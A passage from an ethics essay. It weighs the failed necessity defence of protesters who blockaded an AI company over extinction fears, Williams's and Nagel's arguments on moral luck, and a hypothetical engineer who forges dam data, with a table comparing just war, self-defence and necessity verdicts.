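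An Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), states that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. But juries don't give reasons, and the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, doesn't mention necessity. So it is unclear whether the judge formally put the necessity defence to the jurors and, if he did, which part of it failed to convince them.

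It would have been hard to justify the blockade under the conditions in *Schoon*, which did not bind the state court but are a useful checklist. Human extinction is a greater evil than a locked door, but courts usually require a more immediate emergency than the one Kaufmyn described. She told KQED, a public broadcaster, that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

The protest had almost no direct effect on the danger. KQED reported that it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Ward had at least stopped some oil. Another defendant, Guido Reichstadter, said the blockades had drawn attention around the world, but attention helps only if politicians or companies act on it. The San Francisco District Attorney says that police offered the protesters a lawful alternative, which was to continue on the public pavement a few feet away. After her conviction,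 Kaufmyn said that the group was shifting its focus from companies to the legislators in City Hall.

None of this shows that the blockade was morally wrong. The protesters acted openly and did little damage, and some defenders of civil disobedience would think the blockade permissible even with a tiny chance of success. But those defenders would have to justify it by its openness and limited damage, because the size of the danger was not enough in court.

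### Judging by the result

Courts and just war theorists judge an act by what a reasonable person could have expected beforehand. Bernard Williams's "Moral Luck" questions whether every choice can be judged that way. It describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with urgent claims on him so that he can live and paint on a tropical island. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, if anything could, so the painter can't know whether he was justified until he finds out whether he has become a great artist.

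Williams distinguished two ways the painter could fail. If an injury on the voyage stopped him from painting, the project would have failed through outside bad luck, and nobody would learn whether it had been a good one. If he arrived and turned out to have no talent, his choice would have been unjustified. In the engineer's case, a lorry crash that destroyed her device would be like the injury. If the fault turned out to be ordinary, she would be more like the painter without talent, because she would have staked everything on a false assumption.

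Her success would come almost entirely from luck. If 10,000 engineers forged the data at dams like hers, about 200 of the dams would have the rare fault. Of those, 120 would hold, including about 20 that would have held anyway. So at most 120 engineers could later claim that their theory had saved the valley, although all 10,000 had made the same choice on the same evidence. Calling only those 120 justified would reward them for which dam they happened to work on.

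Williams replied that success changes how the painter can look back on his own life. He did not claim that it would let the painter justify himself to the family he left, who might still have a fair complaint however good the paintings were. Thomas Nagel, whose essay of the same name began as a response to Williams, thought this showed only that a person's deepest feelings about his life need not be moral ones.

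Nagel accepted that luck affects how people judge political risks. He wrote that if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody failure, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. Someone who takes such a risk may well feel this way, and perhaps should. But an engineer who has to decide tonight can't yet know the outcome, so "only if it works" is no use as a guide. The inspector in prison could also reject that standard even if the dam held.

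### The engineer's options

The three practices lead to different verdicts on different acts at the dam. The last row of the table shows, for comparison, an act that breaks the owner's rules but has a good chance of success.

| Act | Just war condition | Self-defence | Necessity defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging data when the team has a 10% chance | Fails | No attacker to resist | Fails |
| Forging data when the team has a 1% chance | Fails a fixed minimum, but might pass on proportionality | No attacker to resist | Almost certainly fails |
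| Opening the gates as the water reaches the top of the wall | Passes | No attacker to resist | Probably passes |

When the team still has a 10% chance, the forgery makes the dam less likely to hold, so nobody who requires a reasonable chance of success could approve of it. The desperate case is less clear-cut, because the forgery nearly doubles the dam's chance of holding. A person who only weighed harms against expected benefits might think this justified a lie and some risk to the inspector. Someone who followed Suárez's rule for wars of choice would not, since the dam would still be about 98% likely to fail. Suárez's exception for defence doesn't obviously justify the forgery either, because the people who would bear its risks are not attacking the valley.

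Self-defence would be relevant if the owner were knowingly letting the dam fail, because he would then be threatening the people below. Even then, it would not excuse endangering the inspector or misleading the specialists.

In court, the thousand lives would help her show that she chose the lesser evil, but she would have trouble meeting the other requirements. The flood might be months away, the device would probably do nothing, and she could report the danger to a dam safety regulator or ask a judge to order repairs. If the regulator had refused to act and the water was already rising, she could more easily argue that there was an emergency and that she had no alternative, but she would still have to explain why she expected a theory with a 2% chance of success to work.

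The engineer can justify opening the gates much more easily if lowering the water is 80% likely to save the dam and will flood one empty field. Everyone can see the danger, and her act directly reduces it, so she is in nearly the same position as the man at the dike. She would not need to deceive the owner, and could telephone him while the gates were opening.
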